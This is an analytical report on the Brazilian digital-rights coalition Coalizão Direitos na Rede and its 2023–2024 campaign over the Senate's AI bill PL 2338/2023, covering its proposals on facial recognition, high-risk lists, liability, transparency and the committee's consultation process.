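# Coalizão Direitos na Rede's campaign on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) in the Senate, 2023–2024

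## Who was campaigning, and what was the Senate deciding?

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, the "Rights on the Network Coalition") is a Brazilian network of more than 50 civil society and academic organisations that work on digital rights. In 2023 and 2024 it campaigned for the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, to pass a general law on artificial intelligence and to strengthen that law's protections for people affected by AI systems. The bill was PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"). The Senate approved a rewritten version in December 2024 and later sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

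### The coalition

Idec, a consumer-protection institute that belonged to CDR from the start, dates the coalition to July 2016 and describes it as a horizontal network that acts through its members. These include university research groups, consumer associations, community radio stations, a hacker club and a children's rights institute. CDR counted 51 members in early 2022 and 52 a year later, when it wrote to the justice minister with proposals on public security (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). Several members had helped shape Brazil's two main internet laws, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014 and the general data protection law of 2018.

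Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) has followed AI regulation since 2020, according to its briefing for deputies, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). An internal working group, the GT IA, does this work. The group said in the coalition's newsletter, *Fala, CDR!* (2023), that it speaks at hearings, produces research and talks to politicians.

A few CDR members seem to have done most of the work on this bill, judging by who signed, sent and presented material, especially LAPIN, a public policy and internet laboratory. Its director, Cynthia Picolo, sent CDR's first long submission to the Senate in June 2022, with a copy to IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), all from LAPIN, wrote the coalition's technical note on the bill, and another member, Me Representa, took part in the review. At hearings in October 2023, the Senate heard Picolo, André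 Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec, Fernanda Rodrigues of the internet research institute IRIS and Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil. In July 2024, Paula Guedes, a researcher in the working group, spoke for CDR itself.

Bioni, who founded one of the coalition's member groups, had also sat on the commission that drafted the bill. This may partly explain why the coalition defended the draft so firmly while asking for changes.

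### The bill that CDR did not want

The Senate already had an AI bill to consider, PL 21/2020, which the deputy Eduardo Bismarck had introduced in 2020 and the Chamber had passed on 29 September 2021. It was mostly a set of principles for developing and using AI. The Chamber handled it under urgency rules and, in the view of Azevedo and colleagues, without broad public participation.

Critics objected that the text gave people no workable means of exercising their rights, set out few duties for companies, created no system of oversight and did not even provide for impact assessments. They also said it did little to stop the most dangerous uses. Another objection concerned Article 6, which instructed public authorities to base liability rules for AI on *responsabilidade subjetiva* (fault-based liability). Under such rules, a victim must prove that the developer or user of a system was at fault.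 Azevedo and colleagues argued that this burden should not fall on the victim, since even developers may struggle to explain or predict how a system behaves.

In its June 2022 submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) applied the same concern to competition law. Pricing software at rival firms might coordinate prices without any manager having ordered it. The managers could then plead that they neither knew about the coordination nor intended it, which would make a rule that depends on fault hard to apply.

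This criticism somewhat overstates the clause's strength. The clause was a guideline for later rules and applied only where legislation did not provide otherwise, so stricter regimes elsewhere in Brazilian law could remain in force. But the default still mattered because much of AI was not covered by any other rule. CDR also supported parts of the Chamber's text. It wanted to keep the clauses on fair competition, and it asked the Senate to retain and widen a copyright exception that let developers mine protected works for training data.

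### The Commission of Jurists and CDR's letters

On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up the Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA), a group of 18 legal experts, to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for drafting the report. Accounts of the commission's origin differ slightly, though both may well be right. CDR credited criticism from civil society and other sectors. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, credited a suggestion from Senator Eduardo Gomes and the wish for a technically advanced text.

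CDR first responded six days later, in an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The coalition welcomed the commission but objected that it included no black or indigenous jurists and took no account of regional balance or of the groups that AI systems most affect. CDR argued that because AI can deepen discrimination by race, gender or class, a body that drafts rules against such harm should include people from the groups at risk. It added that law alone could not settle questions such as algorithmic opacity, and that the commission needed computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. CDR asked Pacheco to appoint new members with attention to gender, race and region, and it asked the commission to form thematic groups of specialists and hold hearings with a more representative set of speakers.

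CDR got at least part of what it wanted on hearings. According to Pacheco, the commission heard more than 70 specialists from civil society, government, universities and business, received 102 written contributions and ordered a study of AI regulation in more than 30 countries. CDR had also asked for members from a range of disciplines, but all 18 people on Pacheco's final list were jurists.

In a letter of 18 April 2022, the coalition also asked that a further bill, PL 5.691/2019, be joined to the three already before the commission. The Senate joined them only in August 2023, at a senator's request.

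The commission delivered its report and draft on 6 December 2022. A draft from outside experts has no legislative standing until a member of Congress introduces it, and for some months nobody did. The Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, was still pending. On 14 April 2023 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) published a second open letter, signed by 18 other organisations and 39 individuals, asking for someone to propose the draft in the Senate. CDR called the Chamber's bill "a mere letter of principles" that stood in the way of real regulation and would not even give businesses legal certainty. It rejected the idea that regulation holds back innovation, and argued that Brazil needed its own law combining risk management with enforceable rights. CDR conceded that the commission's draft needed improvement, but wanted it to be the text under debate.

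Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 nineteen days later, on 3 May 2023, according to the Senate's own log of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). CDR's technical note gives the date as 6 May, but that was a Saturday. It is hard to tell whether the letter hurried Pacheco, because his written justification for the bill thanks the jurists and does not mention the letter.

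On 14 June 2023, CDR followed with a letter supporting the new bill. Azevedo and colleagues cite the letter in arguing that PL 2338/2023 grew out of a continuous discussion and should not be treated as a rival to the earlier proposals. Their description is conciliatory, since the bill was designed to replace those proposals.

### What the bill would have done

The easiest way into the original text is through a case. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan.

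Before using the system, the bank would have to tell her that the process was automated, what the system was for and what role humans played. After the refusal, she could ask for a free explanation of the criteria and main factors, which the bank would have to provide within 15 days (extendable once). Because the decision significantly affected her interests, she could also contest it and ask for a human to review it. The bank could refuse human review only if it proved that such review was impossible, and it would then have to offer her another effective form of reconsideration. If a decision was irreversible, or put life or physical safety at risk, a human would have to make the final decision. Protection against discrimination and the right to privacy would apply throughout.

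The bank's other duties depended on the system's level of risk. Every supplier would have to classify its own system before putting it on the market, and the supervisory authority could overrule that classification. Pacheco's text listed 14 high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring, access to education and welfare, medical applications, criminal investigation and border control. These uses stayed legal but required extra documentation, testing and human supervision. The authority could add to the list.

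The bill's excessive-risk category, above high risk, banned systems that use subliminal techniques to induce harmful behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, and general social scoring by the state where it was illegitimate or disproportionate. The same section let police use remote biometric identification, chiefly live facial recognition in public places, if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it. This applied in three situations: the prosecution of crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, the search for victims or missing persons, and crimes in progress. CDR would ask for stricter limits on this use.

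The bill required an algorithmic impact assessment for any high-risk system. This was a documented study of the system's known and foreseeable risks, its benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the measures taken to prevent or reduce that harm. The assessors needed functional independence, though in general they could work for the company. They had to update the assessment as long as the system was in use. If harm might be irreversible, they also had to consider incomplete or even speculative evidence. The conclusions, except for trade secrets, would go into a public database.

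The draft reversed the Chamber's approach to liability. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would face strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), so victims would not have to prove fault, and each company would be liable for its share in the damage. For all other systems, the law would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. Companies would keep some defences, such as that the victim or a third party alone had caused the harm. Consumer cases would stay under the existing consumer code.

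The draft left it to the executive branch to name a supervisory authority, which would issue rules, investigate and impose penalties. The authority could suspend an AI system and fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction.

Pacheco said these rules created no conflict between rights and innovation, because clear duties give companies predictability. That is optimistic, since assessments and documentation cost money, and the bill itself let the authority set different conditions for small firms and startups.

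### How the committee worked

Pacheco then asked the Senate to create the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA), with 13 full members and 13 alternates. The Senate approved his request, Requerimento 722/2023, on 15 August 2023. The request's log, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), shows that the committee met the next day and elected Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair. Viana then named Eduardo Gomes rapporteur, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta 2ª Reunião* (2023).

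The committee had 120 days to examine the bills related to the jurists' report, according to the mandate Gomes read out in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). It took sixteen months, and the Senate extended its term five times, on 12 December 2023 and on 14 May, 17 July, 11 September and 13 November 2024.

The chair ran the meetings and the agenda, while the rapporteur, Gomes, drafted the text, so he was the person campaigners needed to persuade. He examined PL 2338/2023 together with the other AI bills the Senate had attached to it, including PL 21/2020, and recommended which of the senators' amendments to accept, accept in part or reject. He put the result in a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full replacement draft. Each new substitute entirely replaced the previous one, so a protection CDR had won in one version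 could be dropped from the next without a separate vote.

Speakers from business associations, universities, government and civil society contributed to this work at ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. Picolo told the coalition's newsletter that the working group welcomed the committee but wanted debate to go beyond those hearings, especially on generative AI and the environment, which had received little attention. The group also hoped to have a say when senators amended the rapporteur's text.

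Once the committee approved a substitute, the text went to the full Senate, where senators could propose further amendments before voting. Approval there would shelve PL 21/2020 and the other attached bills, but it would not make the bill law. Because the bill started in the Senate, it would go to the Chamber of Deputies for review and return to the Senate if the Chamber changed it. The jurists had been asked to write a substitute for the Chamber's bill, but Pacheco filed their draft as a new Senate bill, which kept the final decision on amendments with the Senate.

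Gomes put these texts before the committee in 2024:

- **24 April:** a preliminary report.
- **7 June:** the first formal report with a substitute.
- **18 June:** a new report with a revised substitute.
- **4 July:** a supplementary opinion with a consolidated substitute.
- **28 November:** a further supplementary opinion and substitute.

He revised the last of these on 3 December and again on 5 December, the day the committee voted. Senators had filed six amendments by the time of the 7 June text. By 3 December the numbering had reached 198, according to the Senado Federal log.

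## What did the coalition want changed in the text?

CDR responded to three versions of the bill: Pacheco's original of May 2023, the preliminary text that Gomes presented on 24 April 2024, and his consolidated text of 4 July 2024. In 2023 it wanted to add protections to a bill it broadly liked. By July 2024 it also wanted to restore clauses that Gomes had cut, including one it had considered far too weak.

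### The technical note of August 2023

Azevedo and colleagues' technical note sets the bill's wording beside the wording CDR preferred. Much of the redrafting concerned transparency. Article 7 gave people a right to information before they contracted or used an AI system. But people whose faces a street camera scans, or whose credit profiles a bank assesses, have not contracted anything. CDR's version extended the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. Azevedo and colleagues also wanted the information to be concise, because a company can defeat the purpose by supplying more than anyone could read, which they called "opacity through transparency".

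Public bodies would have had stricter duties. A new article would have made them publish each system's risks, supplier, price and energy use, and explain how to contest its decisions, without being asked. Companies would also have had to document their energy and water use. The proposal cited a Google data centre in Uruguay that could use 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much as 55,000 people drink in a day. This was a projected maximum for the whole data centre, so it is little guide to how much water a single AI system uses. The proposal criticised companies for not publishing enough to work that out.

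Their boldest proposals concerned prohibited uses. CDR wanted to add five to the bill's list:

- emotion recognition
- biometric identification for public security, whether live or from recordings
- scoring individuals on their risk of committing crimes
- searching large sets of police data for hidden patterns about people and crimes
- lethal autonomous weapons

Pacheco's bill classed crime-risk scoring and the analysis of police data as high risk. Azevedo and colleagues objected that classing these uses as high risk amounted to permitting them. They also proposed deleting the duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition, because they thought this safeguard implied that such systems were acceptable. The proposal was risky, because if senators had accepted the deletion without banning the systems, people would have lost the warning and gained no protection in return.

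The bill did not guarantee the supervisory authority's independence. CDR's version of Article 32 gave the authority functional, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. The coalition would accept the ANPD as the authority if it got wider powers, more money and more expert staff. CDR wanted the authority to audit AI systems regardless of trade secrets, order external audits and accredit research institutions to see audit data. But its proposed wording allowed an audit to breach a trade secret only if the authority strictly needed the information and had a well-founded suspicion of illegality.

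CDR was less specific about generative AI, offering proposals but no draft article. It wanted regulators and research centres to have access to training data, partly to find out who was profiting from copyrighted work and traditional knowledge. It also wanted developers to report how many people they employed to label data and moderate content, and those workers' pay and conditions. It suggested considering watermarks for AI-generated content but conceded that people could evade them.

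Azevedo and colleagues had doubts about the bill's liability rules but proposed no alternative wording. They welcomed strict liability for high-risk systems but disliked the default rule, which still depended on fault, even with the burden of proof reversed. They also worried about making each company liable only for its share in the damage, since a victim might struggle to work out who in a long supply chain had done what. Because the Civil Code already imposed strict liability for inherently risky activities, they questioned whether AI needed a separate regime.

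### The April draft and the argument over facial recognition

Gomes's preliminary text of 24 April 2024 changed what CDR had to argue about. The committee invited suggestions until 8 May, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The joint submission by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its partners is dated 9 May. The partners included the campaign #TireMeuRostoDaSuaMira ("take my face out of your sights"), the criminal justice network Rede de Justiça Criminal and the criminal law institute IBCCRIM.

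The draft's Article 14 prohibited live remote biometric identification in public places, then made four exceptions. Police could use it:

- in a criminal investigation, with a judge's prior approval, reasonable signs of the suspect's involvement and no other way to obtain the evidence
- to find victims or missing people, or when someone's life or physical safety was in imminent danger
- to deal with crimes in progress that carried a maximum sentence above two years
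- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants or other court-ordered restrictions

Gomes dropped the original bill's requirement for a specific federal law and added the exception for fugitives and people with outstanding warrants. That exception may well be the broadest, because finding them by camera requires comparing every face with a database.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) and its partners proposed ending the article at the word "prohibited". They argued that under any of the exceptions, cameras would still scan everyone who passed, and that such surveillance discourages people from assembling and speaking freely. But their wording kept the phrase "in real time", so it would not have covered police running facial recognition on recorded footage, which CDR had wanted to ban in 2023.

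CDR's evidence on errors and cost is uneven. It described several Brazilian cases of mistaken identity, including a football fan whom police escorted through a packed stadium in Sergipe. The authorities there then dropped the system. These cases show harm but not how often it happens. In the 2023 note, Azevedo and colleagues cited a Welsh police trial in which more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. That figure is a share of the alerts, not of all the faces scanned. When police scan a large crowd for a few suspects, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Azevedo and colleagues also cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence that facial recognition works less well for black people and women. *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses gender from a photograph, which is a related but different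 task.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Open Letter* of July 2024 puts average public spending per facial recognition arrest at R$440,000. It attributes the figure to "a recent study" without explaining which costs or arrests the study counted. An average like this falls as arrests accumulate, and it leaves out other results, such as missing people found. The figure may be right, but on its own it cannot show that the technology is inefficient. That would also require a comparison with the cost of an arrest by ordinary policing.

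Better software would reduce wrongful arrests, but the cameras would still scan everyone, so the objection to mass scanning does not depend on any of these figures.

In his June report, Gomes (2024) argued, without giving data, that widespread use had shown that biometric identification generally cannot cause significant harm. The argument may hold for checking a customer's identity at a bank, but it is much weaker for police cameras, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

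CDR also had a legal objection. Pacheco's bill required a judge's authorisation even for crimes in progress, although the constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a warrant. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that the clause would be unconstitutional from the start. That conclusion seems too strong, since a rule about when police may use a surveillance tool doesn't necessarily restrict their power of arrest. But the clause was impractical, because a crime in progress would usually be over before a judge could rule.

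The April draft also removed the bill's list of high-risk uses. Regulators would instead decide later what counted as high risk, using 13 criteria such as scale, reversibility and the effect on vulnerable groups. According to Senado Federal, Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, argued for this kind of flexibility at the April meeting because a low-risk use could become high-risk as technology changes.

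Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its partners wanted both a list and criteria. They proposed restoring ten uses to the list, including hiring, credit scoring and health care, and letting regulators add others. This largely answers Pontes's point, because a list can set a minimum without preventing updates. The groups left biometrics and predictive policing off the list because they wanted both banned.

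Health was the coalition's main example. Under the draft, regulators would consider medical applications only where there was a risk to physical integrity, but CDR argued that managing health services could not be neatly separated from care. It cited software that might look administrative but calculated kidney function differently for black patients and left them at the bottom of transplant lists for years.

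The section on autonomous weapons surprised CDR even more. Gomes had prohibited weapons without meaningful human control but set detailed conditions for using others. The coalition wanted a complete ban. It argued that Brazil should debate any further rules for a separate law, and pointed out that the draft already excluded national defence from its scope.

### What Gomes changed in June

Gomes accepted several of these points in June. His report is undated, but its recommendations on the first six amendments match those in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for 18 June, so the report is either the 18 June text that CDR later wanted back or a very similar version.

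The June text banned autonomous weapons and omitted the conditions for using them. But it still exempted systems developed and used only for national defence, so the ban would not have applied to purely military weapons. It also restored a list of high-risk uses, now with 13 entries, and let regulators identify more. Some entries had new qualifications. Medical systems, for example, counted only if they posed a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. One new entry covered large-scale automated recommendation of content to maximise the time people spend online.

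Parts of Gomes's text closely resemble CDR's 2023 technical note. CDR had proposed dividing companies into developers, suppliers and those who apply a system, and Gomes adopted the same three roles. He gave the authority power to audit systems when necessary to check compliance, order external and independent audits, and accredit institutions under criteria open to public consultation. CDR's draft had used almost the same words, but Gomes left out its phrase "regardless of trade secrets" and required auditors to keep information confidential. The similarities are fairly good evidence that his team used CDR's work, though both texts may have drawn on a common source. Gomes also thanked the coalition by name in his report.

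Gomes dropped the special liability regime. The Consumer Code would govern consumer cases and the Civil Code most others. Judges could reverse the burden of proof if a victim lacked the means to prove a claim or if the system's workings made proof excessively difficult. This addressed CDR's doubts about creating a separate regime, but victims outside consumer relations lost the automatic strict liability that Pacheco's bill had offered for high-risk systems.

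The revised bill moved biometric identification into the article on excessive risk, which made it look more restricted, but kept all four exceptions. For crimes in progress, police would only have to inform a judge immediately after using the technology.

### The seven conditions of July

Coalizão Direitos na Rede found much to praise in Gomes's text of 4 July. It welcomed the ban on autonomous weapons, the rules for general-purpose and generative AI, the liability regime and the measures against direct and indirect discrimination. It also approved of the choice of the ANPD as the competent authority, which the June text had left to the executive. The coalition supported passing the bill on seven conditions:

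| Provision in the 4 July text | What CDR asked for |
|---|---|
| Article 13 I, opening words: prohibits certain systems "with the purpose of" causing specified effects | Delete the reference to purpose |
| Article 13 I (a) and (b): covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that cause or are likely to cause harm | Delete the link to harm |
| Article 13 VII: prohibits live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions | Remove the exceptions, or at least suspend them until a federal law sets purposes and safeguards |
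| Article 14: omits credit scoring from the high-risk list | Restore it, with a possible exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Article 14 IX, X and XI: treats certain police, investigative and emotion-recognition systems as high risk | Prohibit them |
| The SIA and its council, the CRIA: include civil society | Make that participation effective and meaningful |
| Articles 6, 8 and 17: contain weaker rights and governance duties | Restore the versions of 18 June |

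An example shows why the first two conditions matter. Suppose a betting company tells an AI system to keep customers playing as long as possible. The system learns to send offers late at night to people who are chasing losses, and some of them fall into debt and depression. Nobody at the company intended this or knew the system had found the pattern.

Under the July wording, the company could argue that exploiting vulnerable people was never the system's purpose. A regulator might infer that purpose if managers learned of the harm and left the system running, but would find this much harder to argue before then. The June text would have covered the system more easily because it applied to techniques with either the "objective or the effect" of inducing harmful behaviour. Under CDR's wording, a regulator would have to prove only that the system exploited a vulnerability to influence behaviour,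 without showing intention or likely harm.

The case for removing the intent requirement is strong, since a system can find a harmful strategy that nobody chose. Removing the harm requirement is harder to defend, because the text, read literally, could then also prohibit a system that uses a patient's anxiety to get her to take her medicine. This second demand was also new. In its May submission, CDR had kept the requirement that the induced behaviour be harmful.

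On biometrics, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) still wanted a ban in July 2024, but would accept, as a minimum, a moratorium until Congress passed a federal law with safeguards at least equal to those for high-risk systems. This was a shift from 2023, when CDR criticised a similar clause in Pacheco's bill as an opening to mass surveillance.

The omission of credit scoring is puzzling. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed an amendment that would have taken it off the high-risk list. Gomes rejected that part of the amendment in June, writing that credit assessments have undeniable consequences for people and should stay on the list. Yet the list attached to his own report does not mention them. This may have been a drafting mistake, or he may have thought the entry on access to essential private services covered credit. But lenders could argue that a loan is not an essential service.

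CDR argued that people often need credit to obtain housing or health care, that scoring uses large amounts of personal data, and that research in Brazil and elsewhere had found discrimination. It added that the European Union's AI Act also treats credit scoring as high risk. The proposed exception for fraud detection was a sensible concession, because requiring lenders to explain exactly how they detect fraud may help people avoid detection.

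The fifth condition grouped several technologies. Item IX covered the search for behavioural patterns in police data, item X the assessment of evidence and the prediction of offences from personal profiles, and item XI emotion recognition. On prediction, CDR cited ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which found racial bias in an American system that scored people's risk of reoffending. On emotion recognition, it cited the lack of scientific agreement that faces reliably reveal emotions and Microsoft's decision to withdraw such tools. Its case against searching police data for patterns had less evidence and relied on the general concern that biased records produce biased results.

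The June text also contradicted itself here. Article 13 V prohibited systems that use someone's traits or past conduct to assess the risk of an offence, but Article 14 X permitted predicting offences from individual profiles as a high-risk use, so an agency could have cited whichever clause suited it.

CDR welcomed the inclusion of civil society in the CRIA but wanted it to have an "active and effective role". It did not specify a number of seats, voting rights or a method of appointment, so senators could have claimed to meet this condition without changing much.

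The last condition concerned the rights and duties that CDR thought Gomes had reduced between June and July. In the June report, the three articles worked like this:

- **Article 6** applied to high-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects. People could demand an explanation of a decision, contest it and seek human review. The explanation had to cover the data, the criteria and how much the system had contributed.
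- **Article 8** required human supervision that allowed the people in charge to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its results and stop it.
- **Article 17** made all companies disclose when people were dealing with AI, be open about their governance and measures against bias, and protect information security. It also required staff training, plus technical documentation for high-risk systems.

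According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), the July version reduced transparency duties and the rights of affected people. CDR's letter does not include the deleted wording, so it is hard to tell from the letter how much was cut from each article.

The June articles were already a compromise. Pacheco's bill had given people a right to an explanation regardless of a system's level of risk, which CDR had praised in 2023. In June Gomes also widened the exemption from human review to include cases where review required "disproportionate effort".

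In an opinion on the 4 July text, the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB called for flexible rules based on general principles and warned that regulation tied to technological standards would quickly become obsolete. That is a reasonable objection to detailed technical requirements, but it applies much less to Article 6, because a person refused a job or a benefit will want to know why, regardless of which technology made the decision.

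## How did the coalition press its case as votes were postponed?

CDR's first dispute with the Senate committee was about procedure. On 20 October 2023, three days after the CTIA's first public hearing, the coalition published a complaint titled "Senadores, precisamos falar sobre inteligência artificial" ("Senators, we need to talk about artificial intelligence"). Its main charge was that the committee had announced a hearing only in the week it took place, and had not made clear who would speak or how it was choosing them. The education NGO Ação Educativa quoted this charge in *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

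Senate records partly support this. *Pauta da 11ª Reunião da CTIA* (Senado Federal, 2023) shows that staff were still correcting the agenda at 17:26 on the evening before the 26 October hearing to confirm a speaker, though this does not prove a late announcement. An agenda issued that evening (Senado Federal, 2023) also lists Cynthia Picolo and Fernanda Rodrigues, both from CDR member organisations, so the committee had not shut the coalition out. CDR objected that outsiders could not see how the committee chose speakers.

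### Many hearings, little notice

The argument resumed in April 2024, when the committee gave the public two weeks to comment on Gomes's preliminary text. It received more than 2,000 pages. On 17 May ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, complained in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate had published none of them. The committee had by then extended the deadline to 22 May, so CDR's joint submission of 9 May was in time. ITS Rio still thought the time too short, since the committee's term was due to end on 18 July and nobody could debate thousands of pages they had not seen. It also pointed out that the Commission of Jurists had published every contribution it received, and that the government had published comments on the Marco Civil in real time.

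ITS Rio also considered the consultation opaque, but it was not simply repeating CDR's position. Opponents of the bill later quoted the institute's count of the obligations in the text, so people with different views of the bill could share this criticism.

On 3 July 2024 Gomes defended the committee's record of consultation. He said that no Senate bill of the previous five years had come close to this one in public hearings, and that anyone who complained of poor access would struggle to prove it. Viana counted twelve hearings, according to Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). A day earlier, Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association (OAB) had counted more than 26, with over 120 speakers, and Gomes had spoken of hundreds. The higher figures presumably include the jurists' hearings.

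Even twelve hearings is a lot for one bill, but holding many hearings does not resolve CDR's complaint, since a committee can still call them at short notice and choose the speakers privately. Gomes gave a better answer when he said that his office would take suggestions from anyone until the day of the vote. That made access easier but did little for transparency, because these suggestions reach the rapporteur out of public view.

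### The July hearings and the vote that did not happen

The committee had Gomes's report on its agenda for 18 June 2024 but did not vote on it. Its next meeting, on 1 July, was another public hearing.

In Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Marcos Pontes, the vice-chair, explained why he had asked for five more hearings. Gomes's text still differed a good deal from Amendment 1, Pontes's shorter, principles-based alternative. Pontes also wanted nobody to be able to say that the Senate had not heard them, and he thought Brazil could learn from other countries' mistakes. He saw no great hurry, but Viana did and asked him to cut the five hearings to three, which left a vote possible that same week.

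Business speakers dominated the first day. They included representatives of the industry confederation CNI, the software association ABES and the AI association Abria. Abria's chair, Rodrigo Scotti, asked for more time and wanted to see how the European Union's AI Act worked in its first year. He also said that uncertainty was hurting investment and that companies needed definitions as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with waiting. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman, argued more consistently for delay. He said that ChatGPT was less than two years old and that the best course was patience.

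In its open letter of 8 July, *Advocating for Brazilian AI regulation that protects human rights*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) wrote that the first list of proposed speakers came entirely from the private sector and consisted disproportionately of white men from the southeast, and that civil society then had to fight for places. Viana said the committee had turned nobody away and had accepted every later suggestion. These accounts are compatible. Paula Guedes, who spoke for CDR on 2 July, began by thanking Senator Alessandro Vieira for a request that added names, so at least some civil society speakers were added after the first list. The additions made the second day much more mixed. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 18ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists nine speakers, including Reporters Without Borders, the trade union federation CUT, the OAB, two professors and two business associations.

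Guedes supported Gomes's text of 18 June and asked for the two changes she considered most urgent, according to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). She wanted the ban on live facial recognition to have no exceptions for policing or criminal justice, and she wanted credit scoring back on the high-risk list. But she spent most of her ten minutes defending the bill. She argued that voluntary principles and company codes of conduct had not prevented harms already happening, such as discrimination and the manipulation of children online. She said opponents of the Consumer Protection Code had warned in the early 1990s that it would hold Brazil back, but the country got safer products instead. She also cited a poll in which at least 73% of Brazilians wanted AI regulated.

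Guedes based her argument about cost on a European Commission study, which estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high risk. For those systems, the extra cost would be almost nothing in sectors that already had similar duties and 5% to 10% elsewhere, though she did not say what this was a percentage of. The figures also concern a different law in a richer market, and Gomes's high-risk list included large-scale content recommendation, which could cover many ordinary online services.

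Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a CDR member, presented her organisation's 2020 survey of AI tools used by Brazilian public bodies, mostly federal, which relied on information requests and questionnaires. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias, and 47% had no measure of whether they worked. Berti said that repeating the survey would mean sending all the requests again, because public bodies still did not publish this information. The survey was four years old, but it is fair evidence against the view that existing laws already dealt with the risks.

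Viana and Gomes both responded on biometrics. Viana worried that a ban would stop a school or university from using cameras to identify its own members. Guedes was talking about the police, but as the lawyer Patricia Peck had noted the day before, the clause covered all publicly accessible places and made exceptions only for public security, which left schools, shops and stadiums in doubt. Gomes said he had narrowed the clause but kept what the Ministry of Justice had asked for on technical grounds. So part of the resistance to CDR's ban came from the federal government, a fact missing from the coalition's complaints about industry lobbying. On credit, Viana said only that it was a matter for the sector.

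Viana closed the hearing by saying he still expected a vote that Thursday, 4 July. On 3 July he called a meeting for the next morning, at which Gomes would read additions to his report rather than a new report. Gomes presented the consolidated text on 4 July, but the committee did not vote. It met again on 9 July, the day after CDR's letter, and again did not vote. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reported that Viana had decided to postpone the vote.

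### Was it lobbying?

Coalizão Direitos na Rede said it had no doubt that private lobbying had already stopped the vote more than once, through last-minute amendments, requests for hearings and direct approaches to politicians. The coalition also alleged that big technology companies had organised foreign trips and private events for the senators most involved, but did not name the trips, events or senators. Another report in Brasil de Fato also blamed technology companies and CNI, along with resistance from the right and far right.

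The transcripts confirm some of this. Business groups asked for more time, and a senator who openly agreed with them obtained the extra hearings. Gomes was irritated and compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race in which someone wants to put all the hurdles in the last 100 metres. The July hearings do not explain why Viana, who had been pressing for a vote, then postponed it. Pontes had his own reasons for delay, because he had argued for a more flexible law since at least April. It is hard to tell whether companies persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

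Viana had promised that the 3 July hearing would be the last, but on 4 September Pontes chaired the opening of another, on self-regulation, under the same request. The five speakers came from CNI, ITS Rio, a law faculty and two Washington organisations, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). None came from CDR, so the coalition's old complaint about the choice of speakers looks justified, at least for this hearing.

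One of the Washington speakers, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association), asked senators to delete Articles 5 and 6, which contained the rights of people affected by AI, and to rely on companies' duties for high-risk systems instead. She argued that the harm usually depends on how someone uses a system, and that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour individual rights. CDR, by contrast, wanted a stronger Article 6. Lang's proposal would also have changed who could act, because a person with a right to an explanation can demand one herself, while a company's general duty often depends on a regulator to enforce it.

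### What industry wanted instead

Most business groups wanted a short law of general principles, with the details left to each sector's regulators. Few said that AI should have no rules. In a November 2023 note, ABES (2023) used civil aviation as its example. The aviation agency, ANAC, had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006, and ABES suggested that it was the body best able to supervise AI in aviation. ABES also wanted to drop the bill's fixed risk categories, which it considered too rigid.

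That works well for aircraft, but less well for a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, because recruitment has no regulator equivalent to ANAC. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, said at the July hearing that sectors with a regulator could face AI rules from the first day, while others would have nobody to write or enforce them. He preferred more self-regulation, which he said took about four months to draft in telecoms, compared with more than two years for some agency rules. Gomes's text already combined a central authority with sectoral regulators, so it at least partly addressed ABES's point.

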